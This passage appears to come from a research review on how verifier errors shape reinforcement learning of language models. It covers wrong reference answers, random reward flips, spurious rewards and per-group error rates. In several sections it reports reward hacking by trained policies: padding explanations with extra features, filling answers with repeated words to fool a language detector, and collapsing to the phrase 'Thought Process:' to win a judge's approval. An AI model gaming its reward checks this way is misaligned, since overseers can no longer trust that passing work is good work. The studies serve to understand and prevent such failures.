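In another experiment, Egashira and colleagues halved the accepted interval around the right answer, keeping only the part above it or only the part below it. This one-sided verifier makes strictly fewer errors than the symmetric one because it accepts only some of the wrong answers that the symmetric one accepts, so any policy has a lower false positive rate and a higher J under it. Yet training with the one-sided verifier gave worse results, especially for OLMo.

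They attribute this to a signal that pushes the policy towards overestimates or underestimates. If the right answer is 79.637, a tolerance of 10% either way accepts answers from about 71.67 to 87.60. A policy that calculates roughly, with errors scattered around some target, is accepted most often if it aims at the middle of that range, which is the right answer. If the verifier accepts only the upper half, the middle is near 83.62, and the policy gets more reward by aiming about 5% too high. Counting the verifier's errors can't reveal this, because the harm comes from where the errors fall.

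### Why false negatives mostly delay

If a verifier rejects correct answers in one format and accepts them in another, only correct answers in the second format earn a reward. These false negatives keep some accurate policies from earning full reward, but every policy that does earn it is fully accurate. The policy can still learn the task, but it first has to abandon the rejected format, which takes time.

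Egashira and colleagues tested an extreme case of this with a verifier that rejected every response in English. The false negative rate started near 1 and fell quickly once the policies learned to get around the rule. Qwen switched to Chinese, while OLMo filled its responses with repeated English words that caused the language detector to misclassify them. Accuracy recovered in both cases after a longer delay, but the verifier's errors had changed how the models wrote, which would matter to anyone who wanted readable English answers.

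The argument requires every problem to have a correct response that the verifier accepts and the policy occasionally produces. If the verifier rejects all answers in a subject, the policy gets no signal there. Recovery was also not always complete within 500 steps. OLMo scored 84.6% with a verifier that required a displayed formula, almost nine points lower than with clean training.

### Degraded copies of an exact verifier

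*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) tests a similar idea on a different task. A program allows or blocks an AI agent's actions based on ten features, such as the tool, the target and the authorisation level. The policy, a four-billion-parameter Qwen model, must explain the program's decisions by naming the features responsible. The features have only 124,416 possible combinations of values, so a computer can find every minimal sufficient reason. This is a set of features whose values guarantee the decision whatever the other features are, and which would no longer guarantee it if any feature were dropped.

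The true reward combines precision (the share of cited features that belong to some minimal reason) with recall (the share of one such reason that the explanation covers). Because this reward is not limited to 0 or 1, J does not apply directly. Arunkumar and colleagues instead use the selection error, the probability that a verifier prefers the worse of two explanations, which is 0.5 for a verifier that chooses at random. They trained against several degraded copies of the exact verifier for 150 steps, starting from a true reward of 0.731. Where the table gives two final values, they come from two random seeds.

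| Verifier during training | Selection error before training | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Rewards sufficient sets of features | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Rewards recall only | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| Checks only the words "allow" or "block" | 0.504 | 0.714 |
| Uses rules with one missing | 0.02 to 0.04 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Flips each feature's cited status with probability 15% | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 |

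The sufficiency reward has the same flaw as a verifier with a trigger word. Adding irrelevant features to a sufficient set leaves it sufficient, so an explanation that cites every feature gets full reward. The policy learned to cite more features, and the average number rose from 6.0 to 7.5 with one seed and from 5.1 to 8.6 with the other. With the first seed, the sufficiency reward on new cases reached 0.940, while the true reward fell to 0.667. Rewarding recall alone also encourages citing extra features, and the result was similar. Training with the verifier that checks only the decision plateaued, because nearly all responses had the right decision from the start and 137 of the 150 steps provided no learning signal.

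Scoring with one rule missing also produces errors that depend on the case and the explanation, but it did no clear harm. It usually ranked explanations correctly, though it gave many of them the wrong score. Using a language model as a judge also did no clear harm, with a final true reward of 0.865. So response-dependent errors aren't always dangerous. The danger depends on whether the policy can produce a worse response that receives at least as much reward as a better one.

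The results with random flips are less favourable to the second view. Flipping each feature with probability 15% did about as much damage as rewarding recall alone, at a similar selection error. This noise differs slightly from the random channel of the earlier theory, because the effect of a flip on the score depends on how many features the explanation cites, and about 80% of responses had at least one flip. Arunkumar and colleagues conclude that optimistic verifiers, which score explanations too high on average, do 2.3 times as much damage as pessimistic ones per unit of selection error. But this figure also adjusts for the steps without a learning signal, and they fitted it after the runs.

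They reproduced only part of this when they repeated the experiment with different software and models. The sufficiency reward again did damage in all ten runs, and in seven of them the effect exceeded two standard errors. But the effect ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 in the original experiment, and they found no explanation for the difference. The selection error is useful as a warning before training, but the audit could detect the loophole only because someone had thought of it and included padded explanations in the test.

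### The reply from the first view

Defenders of "rate, not fate" can answer that the design of these experiments guaranteed the result. Egashira and colleagues planted words that could earn reward on any problem, whatever the answer, and chose a task on which the models could easily produce them. They acknowledge that real verifiers may have several interacting faults, and that the next step is to test domains such as programming. Their results also show that a policy exploits a trigger only if it produces the trigger and is rewarded for it reliably enough. "Python" did severe damage when it always worked but almost none when it worked half the time, and a model that never wrote the word was unaffected.

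Natural errors can be harmless too. In Zhang's experiment with leaky test suites, false positives inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but according to Gupta and Joshi they made only a 0.20-point difference on held-out problems. A wrong program that passes the tests for one problem doesn't necessarily give the policy a way to pass the tests for another.

The objection that the errors are artificial is weaker against the sufficiency reward, which is a standard measure in research on explanations. It also doesn't apply to every failure with a trigger phrase. Gupta and Joshi describe training a policy against a language model judge that tended to approve responses with an opening typical of reasoning. Nobody had planted this error, but the policy learned to exploit it, and 94% of its outputs became the words "Thought Process:".

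## The view that wrong reference answers are a separate and harmful kind of noise

Unlike a trigger phrase, a wrong reference answer affects only one prompt. On that prompt, even a checker that works properly will always accept the wrong answer and reject the right one. Gupta and Joshi cite audits that found such errors in 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, and in about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a set of human judgements of steps in mathematical solutions. They treat these errors separately from exploitable false positives because the policy cannot cause them.

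### A negative index on a single prompt

Suppose the reference answer for a prompt is wrong. The policy gives the correct answer 60% of the time, the reference answer 10% of the time and other wrong answers 30% of the time.

| Response | Share | True reward | Verifier reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 60% | 1 | 0 | −0.33 |
| Wrong, matches the key | 10% | 0 | 1 | +3.00 |
| Wrong in another way | 30% | 0 | 0 | −0.33 |

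The verifier rejects every correct response, so ρ⁻ = 1. It accepts 10 of every 40 incorrect ones, so ρ⁺ = 0.25 and J = 1 − 0.25 − 1 = −0.25. On any prompt with a wrong reference answer, J equals −ρ⁺.

The advantages are for a large group, with an average reward of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.3. In Rad and colleagues' bandit model, an update changes each mode's parameter in proportion to its share times its advantage. If each row is a single mode, that gives −0.2 for the correct answer, −0.1 for the other mistakes and +0.3 for the answer in the key. Training therefore suppresses the correct answer more than the other mistakes because the correct answer is more common. As the answer in the key spreads, ρ⁺ rises towards 1 and J falls towards −1. A policy trained on this prompt alone would eventually always give the wrong answer in the key.

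Averaging J over the data set hides the prompts where it is negative. If 5% of prompts have keys like this one and the verifier is perfect on the rest, the average J is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−0.25) ≈ 0.94. A policy that memorised every key would earn full reward and still answer 95% of the training prompts correctly. Wrong keys can therefore do only limited damage on the training prompts, as bad labels do to a classifier. Their effect on new prompts depends on how the policy generalises.

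### Averaging over visits and averaging across prompts

Verifier errors average out on a prompt if they occur independently each time the prompt is visited. Suppose each visit has a 20% chance that all the verdicts on the prompt are inverted. Over 13 visits, as in the Tulu 3 test runs, only 0.7% of prompts receive inverted verdicts on most visits. If inversion is instead determined once per prompt, with the same 20% probability, 20% of prompts receive inverted verdicts on all 13 visits.

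Supervised learning usually can't use this kind of averaging, because another pass over the data only repeats the recorded labels. Angluin and Laird's customs official can still find the right rule, because one rule has to cover all travellers and the correct labels on most of them outweigh the wrong labels on a few. If the official could make a separate rule for each traveller, the labels on other travellers would no longer help correct a wrong one.

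A policy can learn a general skill and memorise answers to individual prompts at the same time. As a simple model, let the log-odds of the right answer against the wrong one on prompt i be u + vᵢ, where u is a skill that all prompts share and vᵢ is what the policy has memorised about prompt i. If a share ρ of the reference answers is wrong, and each wrong one lowers u as much as a right one raises it, u rises at (1 − ρ) − ρ = 1 − 2ρ times the speed it would if they were all right. But vᵢ depends only on the reference answer for prompt i, so if that answer is wrong, vᵢ falls every time the policy trains on the prompt. The policy can therefore get better at new prompts, where only u matters, while it learns wrong answers to some of the training prompts.

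This no longer holds if the model memorises so readily that u hardly changes, or if the wrong keys share a pattern. For example, if an annotator always forgets to convert minutes into hours, most keys for problems that need the conversion will be wrong, and the policy will learn the mistake as a general rule.

Wilson and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, tested the effect of shared error patterns by measuring gradients in five models. Randomly flipping up to 30% of the correct labels left the direction of the update intact, while flipping the same share by a common rule destroyed it. They also show that if errors are unrelated across prompts, the misdirection vanishes as the batch grows, however many labels are wrong. These results concern single updates. Over a whole training run, policies trained on correct labels still performed better in the end.

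### Keys that the policy can and cannot reach

In RLVR, a wrong reference answer affects the loss only if the policy produces that answer, whereas in classification a wrong label always affects it. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) therefore calls a wrong label active if the policy gives that answer with positive probability, and inactive otherwise. An active label makes J negative. With an inactive label, the verifier rejects every response, so J is 0, all advantages are zero and the prompt is wasted.

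In practice the distinction is a matter of degree, because a language model gives almost any short answer some probability. An answer with a probability of 10% appears at least once in 57% of groups of eight responses, and an answer with a probability of 1% does so in 8%.

Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 mathematics problems. To create inactive noise, they replaced correct reference answers with strings the model was unlikely to write. To create active noise, they replaced them during training with wrong answers the model had just generated. The table gives average scores on six mathematics benchmarks and on three broader tests of science and academic reasoning. Before training, the model averaged 24.8 on the mathematics benchmarks and 27.7 on the broader tests.

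| Share of wrong keys | Mathematics, inactive | Mathematics, active | Broader tests, inactive | Broader tests, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 38.2 | 60.9 | 56.8 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 37.0 | 58.0 | 52.6 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 35.5 | 57.2 | 49.1 |
| 70% | 36.8 | 35.0 | 54.7 | 46.7 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 21.7 | 51.8 | 25.8 |

Active labels hurt the model more than inactive ones at every noise rate, and at 90% they left it worse than before training. The gap in mathematics scores was small between 30% and 70%, and the scores fell unevenly, so differences of a point or two probably mean little. More data helped with both kinds of noise. With 4,000 problems and half of the reference answers wrong, the mathematics scores were 40.5 for inactive labels and 37.8 for active ones.

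Unlike real misprints, the active labels in this experiment change to match the policy's current mistakes. A misprint stays the same, so it may become inactive as the policy improves, or the policy may learn to produce it after many repetitions.

Yang and colleagues also derive a condition under which right keys outweigh wrong ones. Let γ measure how much reinforcing the correct answer to a cleanly labelled prompt also raises the probability of the correct answer to a prompt with a wrong key. Let G_c and G_n be the average sizes of the advantages on the two kinds of prompt. If the correct answer starts out more probable than the one in the key, it gains ground early in training as long as the share of wrong keys is below

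ρ_c = γG_c / (γG_c + G_n).

With equal advantages, this limit is 50% for γ = 1 and 20% for γ = 0.25. Above it, training favors the wrong answers. The limit may be too low, because the derivation weights the harm by the total share of wrong keys, as if they all pushed the model in the same direction. Wilson and Huang's results suggest that unrelated errors largely cancel.

The training runs do show that learning from some prompts improves answers to others. With half of the keys wrong and active, the model's most common answer became correct on more than 60% of the problems in each group, including the group whose keys were wrong. Accuracy then levelled off.

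### Training on verified wrong answers

Shao and colleagues reported in *Spurious Rewards* (2025) that a model trained entirely on wrong reference answers came within 5 percentage points of one trained on correct answers when both were tested on the 500 problems in MATH-500. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, argue that this result is invalid because many of the "wrong" answers were right. Shao and colleagues had used answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B that didn't match the original reference answers. Zhu and Kang checked 20 of them by hand and found that eight were correct. Some problems had several valid answers but only one in the reference, and in other cases the checker had missed an equivalent form.

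To clean the data, Zhu and Kang asked the language model GPT-5 Pro for all correct answers to each problem and used a symbolic checker to compare the supposedly wrong keys with these answers. A second model, GPT-5, judged the keys that did not match. Zhu and Kang then inspected 100 cases by hand, added the judge's mistakes to its instructions and repeated the process with a new sample. They found no errors in the final 100, which puts the judge's error rate below about 3% with 95% confidence. They removed the 16.4% of keys that turned out to be correct and kept 12,769 problems.

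They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on this set. With only wrong keys, its accuracy was 9.0 points lower than with correct keys on MATH-500, and 10.0 and 8.5 points lower on problems from two American competitions, AIME and AMC. Rewarding any response that put its answer in a box worked at least as well as using only wrong keys. The drop in accuracy grew from 1.5 points with 10% wrong keys to 9.8 points with 100%, and they found no threshold below which wrong keys were harmless.

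These wrong keys were highly active because they came from the same model's earlier mistakes. The model earned 149% more reward on them than on correct keys, and its responses became shorter and less varied. When it had several attempts at each problem, its solve rate was up to 6.1 points lower than before training.

Zhu and Kang also used random integers between 1 and 1,000 as keys, and accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below that of the untrained model. If unreachable keys only wasted prompts, they would not be expected to lower accuracy. Accidental matches may have caused the drop. A single accepted response in a group of 16 has an advantage of +3.87, and this run had no correct keys to counteract such random updates and no KL penalty to limit the drift.

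Contamination probably explains only part of the disagreement with Shao and colleagues. If the loss in accuracy rises evenly between 10% and 100% wrong reference answers, removing the 16.4% that were correct should lower accuracy by about 1.5 points, but the two results on MATH-500 differ by at least four.

The same paper tests natural errors in a task where the model turns questions into database queries. Zhu and Kang took 600 examples from BIRD, a widely used training set, and found mistakes in 372 of them (62%). One person corrected each mistake and another checked the correction. Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower after training on the original examples than after training on the corrected ones. Training made ten passes over the data, so each wrong query gave the same misleading feedback ten times. A method designed to correct for noisy rewards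 did not close the gap.

### Why some models tolerate wrong keys

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, found more tolerance, even though their wrong keys were active and persistent. They drew 96 responses to each chosen problem and made the most frequent wrong answer the key. They trained on 2,048 problems, about 15 times each. When up to 30% of the keys were wrong, most results stayed close to those from clean training. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70% wrong keys. Llama models in these subjects, and a Qwen model on graph puzzles, got worse at 50% or more.

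They attribute the difference to memorisation. In mathematics, Llama's training reward rose almost equally fast whatever the share of wrong reference answers, so Llama was fitting wrong answers about as easily as right ones. In the simple model above, this corresponds to learning through vᵢ instead of u. Llama also often reached correct answers through reasoning that did not support them.

Zhu and Kang's objection may apply here too. Rahman and colleagues used an automatic checker to decide which answers were wrong, and an answer that a model often gives but the checker rejects may well be correct. Some of the reference answers they treated as wrong could therefore have been correct, which would make the models look more robust than they are.

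A further experiment suggests that wrong reference answers do harm beyond wasting prompts. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) changed reference answers at random by small amounts or reversed their signs. Training still worked well when 60% of them were wrong. When 90% were wrong, about 120 correct ones remained, yet the result was worse than training on a single correct example.

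Wrong keys can also become more common during training if the policy produces them itself. In some training without reference answers, the key is whichever answer the policy gives most often, so a wrong key is always active. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) found that such training first improved a model and then made it collapse as the keys became less accurate. Masking the wrong keys stabilised training, which suggests they were the main cause. In a similar run by Rahman and colleagues, the policy learned to answer 0 to unrelated science questions, even after working out the correct result, because its responses then all agreed. Errors that differ between prompts at first can therefore become the same error across many prompts.

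### A different error from random flips

Defenders of "rate, not fate" can accept these results, because their theory predicts improvement only where J is positive. Suppose again that each time training visits a prompt, the verifier has a 20% chance of inverting all its verdicts. Averaged over visits, J is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6 on every prompt. Now suppose instead that 20% of prompts have a wrong key like the one in the first example, and the rest have correct keys. The average J is higher, at 0.75, but J is −0.25 on the prompts with wrong keys and stays negative however often training returns to them. A wrong key also rewards one particular wrong answer, which the policy can then learn, whereas inverted verdicts reward all wrong answers equally.

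Gupta and Joshi likewise list Zhu and Kang's wrong labels separately from the random flips of whole questions that Lv and colleagues tested. Zhu and Kang object that random flips are a poor model of practice, because rule-based checkers are deterministic. They add that engineers can often fix a faulty checker, but wrong annotations are a lasting problem in large data sets.

Their mathematics experiments have a similar weakness, because a human slip or a misprint may not match an answer that the model tends to give. Even when the wrong reference answers were chosen from the model's own mistakes, an error rate of 10% lowered the score by only 1.5 points. The database experiment is better evidence about natural errors, but 62% of its training examples were wrong.

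## Whether random reward flips leave the final result unchanged in training runs

Rad and colleagues' theory predicts that a training run with randomly flipped rewards should reach the same final result as a clean one if J is positive and no penalty ties the policy to a reference model. Their own runs on programming tasks stopped too early to test this. Other researchers have also flipped rewards at random in mathematics and programming, and found losses ranging from almost nothing to about 30 percentage points.

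### Flipping whole questions

In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) inverted the rewards of entire questions, so that every correct response to a chosen question earned 0 and every incorrect one earned 1. They used proximal policy optimisation instead of GRPO. According to Gupta and Joshi, Qwen2.5-7B started at 4.82% on MATH-500 and reached 75.85% with clean rewards and 72.02% with 40% of the questions flipped. J was 0.2 in the 40% run, yet the model made about 95% of the clean run's gain. With half of the questions flipped, J is zero, and the model learned nothing, as the theory predicts.

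Llama-3.1-8B doesn't fit the theory well, because it collapsed at 30% flips, where J is 0.4 and learning should only be slower. Rahman and colleagues saw a similar contrast between Qwen and Llama models trained with wrong reference answers. The cause may be different, though, because a wrong reference answer rewards one particular wrong answer and flipped verdicts don't.

Llama may also be less stable in this kind of training, with or without noise. When Plesner and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on programming problems with clean rewards, its score peaked at 0.658 and then fell to 0.505. With 10% of groups flipped, it peaked at 0.651 and fell to 0.542, so the flips contributed little to the decline in that setup.

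### Four ways to flip one test result in ten

In their main experiments, Plesner and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B and GLM4 9B on 374 short Python problems from the MBPP benchmark, each with three unit tests. They sampled 16 responses per prompt and used no KL penalty. The reward was the share of tests a program passed. They then scored the models on 90 other problems without flipping any test results.

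The comparison covered four kinds of noise, each of which flips any given test result with a probability of 10%. J is therefore 0.8 in every case, and the four differ only in how the flips are grouped.

| Results that flip together | Qwen3 8B, best | Qwen3 8B, last | GLM4 9B, best | GLM4 9B, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No flips | 0.900 | 0.884 | 0.905 | 0.884 |
| All results in the group | 0.891 | 0.883 | 0.900 | 0.895 |
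| One test, for all responses in the group | 0.893 | 0.881 | 0.891 | 0.869 |
| All tests of one response | 0.864 | 0.863 | 0.866 | 0.835 |
| None (each result flips separately) | 0.854 | 0.852 | 0.875 | 0.864 |

Flips that affect the whole group lowered the best score by 0.5 to 1.4 points, and flips that affect single responses lowered it by 3.0 to 4.6 points. The last three rows come from one or two runs per model, so the exact sizes of the drops are uncertain, but both models show the same pattern.

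Plesner and colleagues repeated the Qwen3 8B runs for whole-group flips with three to six random seeds per noise rate. The table averages the scores at two fixed steps late in training (239 and 259) to avoid selecting each run's highest score, which could be high by chance.

| Groups flipped | J | Late score | Difference from clean (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.890 | – | – |
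| 10% | 0.8 | 0.884 | −0.6 | −3.0 to +1.8 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 0.884 | −0.6 | −2.9 to +1.8 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 0.870 | −2.0 | −4.2 to +0.2 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 0.806 | −8.4 | −13.1 to −3.8 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.355 | −53.5 | −107.3 to +0.3 |

At noise rates up to 20%, the results are compatible with no loss or with a loss of almost three points, so Plesner and colleagues decline to name a safe noise rate. The intervals also cover only the variation between seeds on the same 90 problems, and using different problems would add more variation. Still, the losses are small compared with the effect of ordinary training choices. In clean runs, sampling only from the most probable tokens that together make up 95% of the probability lowered Qwen's best score from 0.900 to 0.829, a bigger drop than 30% noise caused.

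At 40% noise, the model clearly does worse, but it seems to lack reliability more than ability. At its best, it solved 75.6% of problems completely on the first attempt, compared with 81.4% in the clean runs. With 16 attempts per problem, the noisy and clean runs both solved 89.4%. A run that was only learning more slowly might show the same pattern.

Two features of the experiment favour the first view. Training visited each problem about 33 times and drew new flips each time, so they largely averaged out. The noise also never affected the −0.25 penalty for responses without a code block. Early responses often reached the length limit before producing any code, so the policy could gain a lot by learning to finish.

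In a variant of the experiment, one random draw per group decided whether all passes became fails, and a second, independent draw decided whether all fails became passes. With both probabilities at 50%, J is zero and the test results give training no direction on average. The score still rose from 0.487 before training to a peak of 0.781, a gain about 70% as large as in the clean runs. This setting used a single seed, but it suggests that much of what the noisy runs learned was to present an answer, which they could learn from a part of the reward that the noise left intact. Plesner and colleagues say they can't fully separate the two kinds of improvement.

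Another experiment used multiple-choice science questions, with one run per setting. The best scores were 0.600 with clean rewards and 0.603 with 30% noise. The untrained model already scored 0.540, so training with clean rewards added only 0.060, and noise had little improvement to reduce.

### Why flipping a whole group costs less

Whole-group flips at rate ρ scale the expected advantages by 1 − 2ρ because they leave the group's standard deviation, σ, unchanged. Each reward rᵢ becomes 1 − rᵢ and the group's average, m, becomes 1 − m, so the new advantage is

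((1 − rᵢ) − (1 − m)) / σ = −(rᵢ − m) / σ = −Aᵢ.

At 10% noise, the policy therefore keeps 80% of the clean signal on average, whatever its accuracy.

Flips of single responses also change σ, and dividing by σ is a nonlinear operation, so the expected advantages are no longer the clean ones times 1 − 2ρ. El Mansouri and colleagues derive that, for large groups and pass/fail rewards, the share of the signal that remains is J · σ_clean/σ_noisy. At 10% noise, this is 80% when half of the responses are correct, 62% when 90% are correct and 26% when 99% are correct. Single flips therefore slow training more as the policy improves, which whole-group flips don't do.

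The contrast is greatest when all responses in a group deserve the same reward. If the verifier rejects all 16 correct responses in a group, every advantage is zero and the group doesn't change the policy. If each reward instead flips independently with a probability of 10%, about 81% of such groups contain at least one mistaken rejection. When only one response is rejected, it gets an advantage of −3.87, which pushes the policy away from a correct response. These pushes cancel out in the long run, but they make each update noisier. Plesner and colleagues caution that the algebra could explain the difference in their results but doesn't prove that it does.

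The factor 1 − 2ρ also describes only the first update on a batch of responses. Later updates on the same batch may run into clipping, which removes the incentive to change a token's probability once it has moved too far from its value at sampling. Plesner and colleagues show that the expected objective for a token is then

(1 − 2ρ) · (clean objective) − ρ · |A| · D,

where D is the distance by which the ratio of new to old probability lies outside the permitted range. The second term pulls the ratio back towards that range, whether or not the response is correct. In addition, Adam, the usual optimiser, rescales each update by the size of recent gradients, so a signal that is 20% weaker doesn't translate into steps that are 20% smaller. And the derivation assumes that every reward flips, which isn't true of groups with a fixed penalty for missing code.

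In the variant with two draws per group, if exactly one draw comes up, all rewards in the group are equal, so the advantages are zero and the signal is empty. Swapping the false positive and false negative rates doesn't change the probabilities of a normal, an inverted and an empty signal. The 25 combinations of rates that Plesner and colleagues tried therefore can't show which kind of error does more harm, a question that Rad and colleagues' unequal results at J = 0.3 had raised.

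### Larger losses in small models

El Mansouri and colleagues flipped the verdict on each response separately and found much larger losses. They trained mainly with Dr. GRPO, the variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, on 7,473 grade-school mathematics problems. They drew five responses per prompt and made ten passes over the data, using a weak KL penalty (β = 0.01), no clipping and one seed.

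| False positive rate, false negative rate | J | Qwen3-0.6B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1.0 | 74.3% | 65.7% |
| 0.05, 0.15 | 0.8 | 71.1% | 60.1% |
| 0.1, 0.2 | 0.7 | 69.4% | 59.8% |
| 0.2, 0.3 | 0.5 | 65.9% | 53.0% |
| 0.3, 0.4 | 0.3 | 62.2% | 50.2% |
| 0.4, 0.5 | 0.1 | 48.4% | 35.0% |

Accuracy falls steadily as J falls in both models. The pattern is less regular on MATH, a harder benchmark. At J = 0.3, Qwen3-4B finished 27.4 points below its clean run, Qwen3-1.7B finished 14.7 points below, and Llama-3.2-3B lost only 0.2 points. Lv and colleagues found the opposite, that Qwen was robust and Llama collapsed, so we can't conclude that one family tolerates noise better in general.

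El Mansouri and colleagues attribute the losses to the KL penalty, and Gupta and Joshi cite it as one reason why the results need not contradict Rad and colleagues. The theory predicts a lower endpoint with a penalty, but only slightly lower in this case. At J = 0.1 and β = 0.01, the formula for the optimal policy multiplies the reference model's odds of a correct response by exp(10), or about 22,000. Even on a problem that the reference model solves only once in 100 attempts, the optimal accuracy is above 99%. The formula treats each problem separately, and the penalty may restrict training more in a network that shares its parameters across problems. But it would have to be far more restrictive than the formula implies to explain a loss of 26 or 31 points.

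The fixed number of passes is a more plausible explanation. Without division by the standard deviation, the average gradient is multiplied by exactly J. At J = 0.1, ten passes therefore provide about as much average signal as one clean pass, along with a lot of noise from groups of only five. Some of the noisy models were also still learning late in training. In separate runs of 50 steps, the unclipped Llama-3.2-1B scored 51.3%, 47.0% and 41.8% at J = 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. After ten passes, or more than 1,100 steps, the scores were 6 to 9 points higher.

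Those shorter runs also tested the effect of adding clipping. Two standard clipping ranges raised the accuracy of the noisy runs by 5.7 to 6.8 points, probably because they limit the damage from any one misleading batch. A much tighter range made the results worse. There was no clean run for comparison, so clipping may help this model with or without noise.

Differences of a few points are also hard to interpret when each setting was run only once. In El Mansouri and colleagues' experiments with Llama-3.2-1B, one run with noisy rewards and their correction for known error rates ended more than five points above the run with clean rewards. The clean run was evidently not the best this model could do, so it is an uncertain baseline for measuring how much noise lowers the score.

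### Gains from rewards that carry no information

*Spurious Rewards*, by Shao and colleagues, reports a result that seems to contradict the theory. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards that did not depend on the response. J is zero for such rewards, so the average update should be zero too. But by Gupta and Joshi's account, the model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. The gains from random rewards largely vanished on a 2025 competition, and Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. Researchers have proposed three explanations.

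#### Clipping

Shao and colleagues argue that clipping favours what the model already tends to do. With random rewards, positive and negative advantages cancel out within the permitted range, but clipping still pushes probabilities back when they leave it. Suppose the range allows changes of 20% either way. A token with a probability of 90% can fall below the lower limit of 72%, but it can't exceed the upper limit of 108%, so clipping can only push its probability up. A token with a probability of 1% can leave the range on either side. Training can thus strengthen likely tokens without any information about correctness, and accuracy rises if those tokens tend to lead to correct answers.

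In Qwen2.5-Math, the habit was reasoning in the style of computer code, but this can't explain every gain from spurious rewards. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained from them on two tasks, Operation and Counterfactual, although it almost never used code before or after training. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B improved on mathematics while moving from code towards ordinary language. Clipping could still have strengthened other habits in these models.

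#### Contamination

The second explanation is that the model had seen the test problems before. Given the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest in 54.6% of cases, while Llama3.1-8B did so in 3.8%. Gupta and Joshi add that on an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment on MATH-500 and again found that random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, while Llama eventually got worse. But it also found that Qwen's starting score was misleadingly low, because the official chat template, a standard wrapper around the prompt, sharply lowered the untrained model's accuracy. Training mostly brought accuracy back to the level the untrained model reached without the template. On this account, the random rewards helped the model recover answers it could already give.

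#### Model strength

Gupta and Joshi summarise a third explanation, which attributes the gains to the strength of the model. Its defenders argue that the bias from clipping is too small to provide a useful signal. They also report gains in models outside the Qwen family, which contamination of Qwen's training data can't explain.

The three explanations partly address different questions. Contamination and model strength explain why a model was capable of higher accuracy than it showed before training, but not why random rewards would bring about the improvement. Clipping could explain how they do, because it strengthens the model's existing tendencies, but this helps only if those tendencies lead to right answers. The studies used different prompts, models and clipping ranges, and Gupta and Joshi consider the dispute unresolved.

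The gains don't refute the calculation that the average update is zero at J = 0, because that calculation leaves out clipping. They also make noisy runs harder to interpret. If a model can gain 21 points from uninformative rewards, a similar gain at J = 0.4 doesn't show that it learned from the verifier. Lv and colleagues' experiment guards against this problem because their Qwen model didn't improve when they flipped the rewards for half of the questions. Its gain at 40% must therefore have depended on the small amount of information left in the rewards. But that information may only have brought out knowledge the model already had. The model's starting score of 4.82% is so low that a poorly suited prompt format may have been partly responsible, and learning a format takes far less feedback than learning mathematics.

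### Telling a slow run from a worse one

The claim about direction holds up well. In the experiments of Rad, Lv and Plesner, the Qwen and GLM models improved whenever J was positive, and the main exception is Lv's Llama model. Within a fixed budget, the claim about the final result holds only for mild noise of the most favourable kind, and even then a loss of up to three points is possible. When the verifier errs on single responses, as real verifiers do, most losses at J = 0.7 to 0.8 were between 2 and 6 points, but one model lost as much as 13.

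None of these experiments continued the noisy runs long enough to show whether the losses are permanent. With 40% of groups flipped, the average signal is a fifth of its clean value, so the 260 steps in Plesner and colleagues' runs correspond to about 52 clean steps. If noise affects only the speed of training, the noisy run should catch up after about 1,300 steps. One of their runs took about 64 GPU-hours, so a run five times as long would take about 320, which is within reach of many research groups.

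The clean GLM4 9B model fell from a peak of 0.905 to 0.884 while training on the same 374 problems, so a noisy run could catch up only because the clean one was getting worse. Egashira and colleagues avoided this by using new problems throughout, but some of their noisy runs were still well behind the clean ones when training ended. A decisive test would use new problems, separate flips for each response, ordinary clipping and no KL penalty, and would continue until the noisy run stopped improving. It would also need several seeds, test problems written after the model's release, and a control run at J = 0 to measure gains that occur even when the reward carries no information. If the noisy runs levelled off below the clean ones, random flips would change the final result as well as the speed of training.

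## Whether the errors of real verifiers depend only on correctness

The experiments with random flips build in the assumption that an error's probability depends only on whether the response is correct. When real verifiers violate this assumption, Cai and colleagues treat their two error rates as averages. Strictly, the assumption fails for any deterministic checker that makes mistakes, because its error rate on a single response is either 0 or 1. The failure matters in practice when the rates vary with something that many prompts or responses share, such as problem difficulty, answer format, response type or training stage.

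### Calculating J separately for each group of problems

One can test this by grading a sample of responses by hand, sorting them by one of these properties, and calculating both error rates in each group. The hypothetical example below sorts 1,000 responses by the form of the reference answer.

| Reference answer | Correct responses | Of these, rejected | Incorrect responses | Of these, accepted | J |
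|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole number or decimal | 480 | 12 (2.5%) | 300 | 6 (2%) | 0.96 |
| Fraction | 100 | 10 (10%) | 80 | 4 (5%) | 0.85 |
| Interval | 20 | 16 (80%) | 20 | 6 (30%) | −0.10 |
| All | 600 | 38 (6.3%) | 400 | 16 (4%) | 0.90 |

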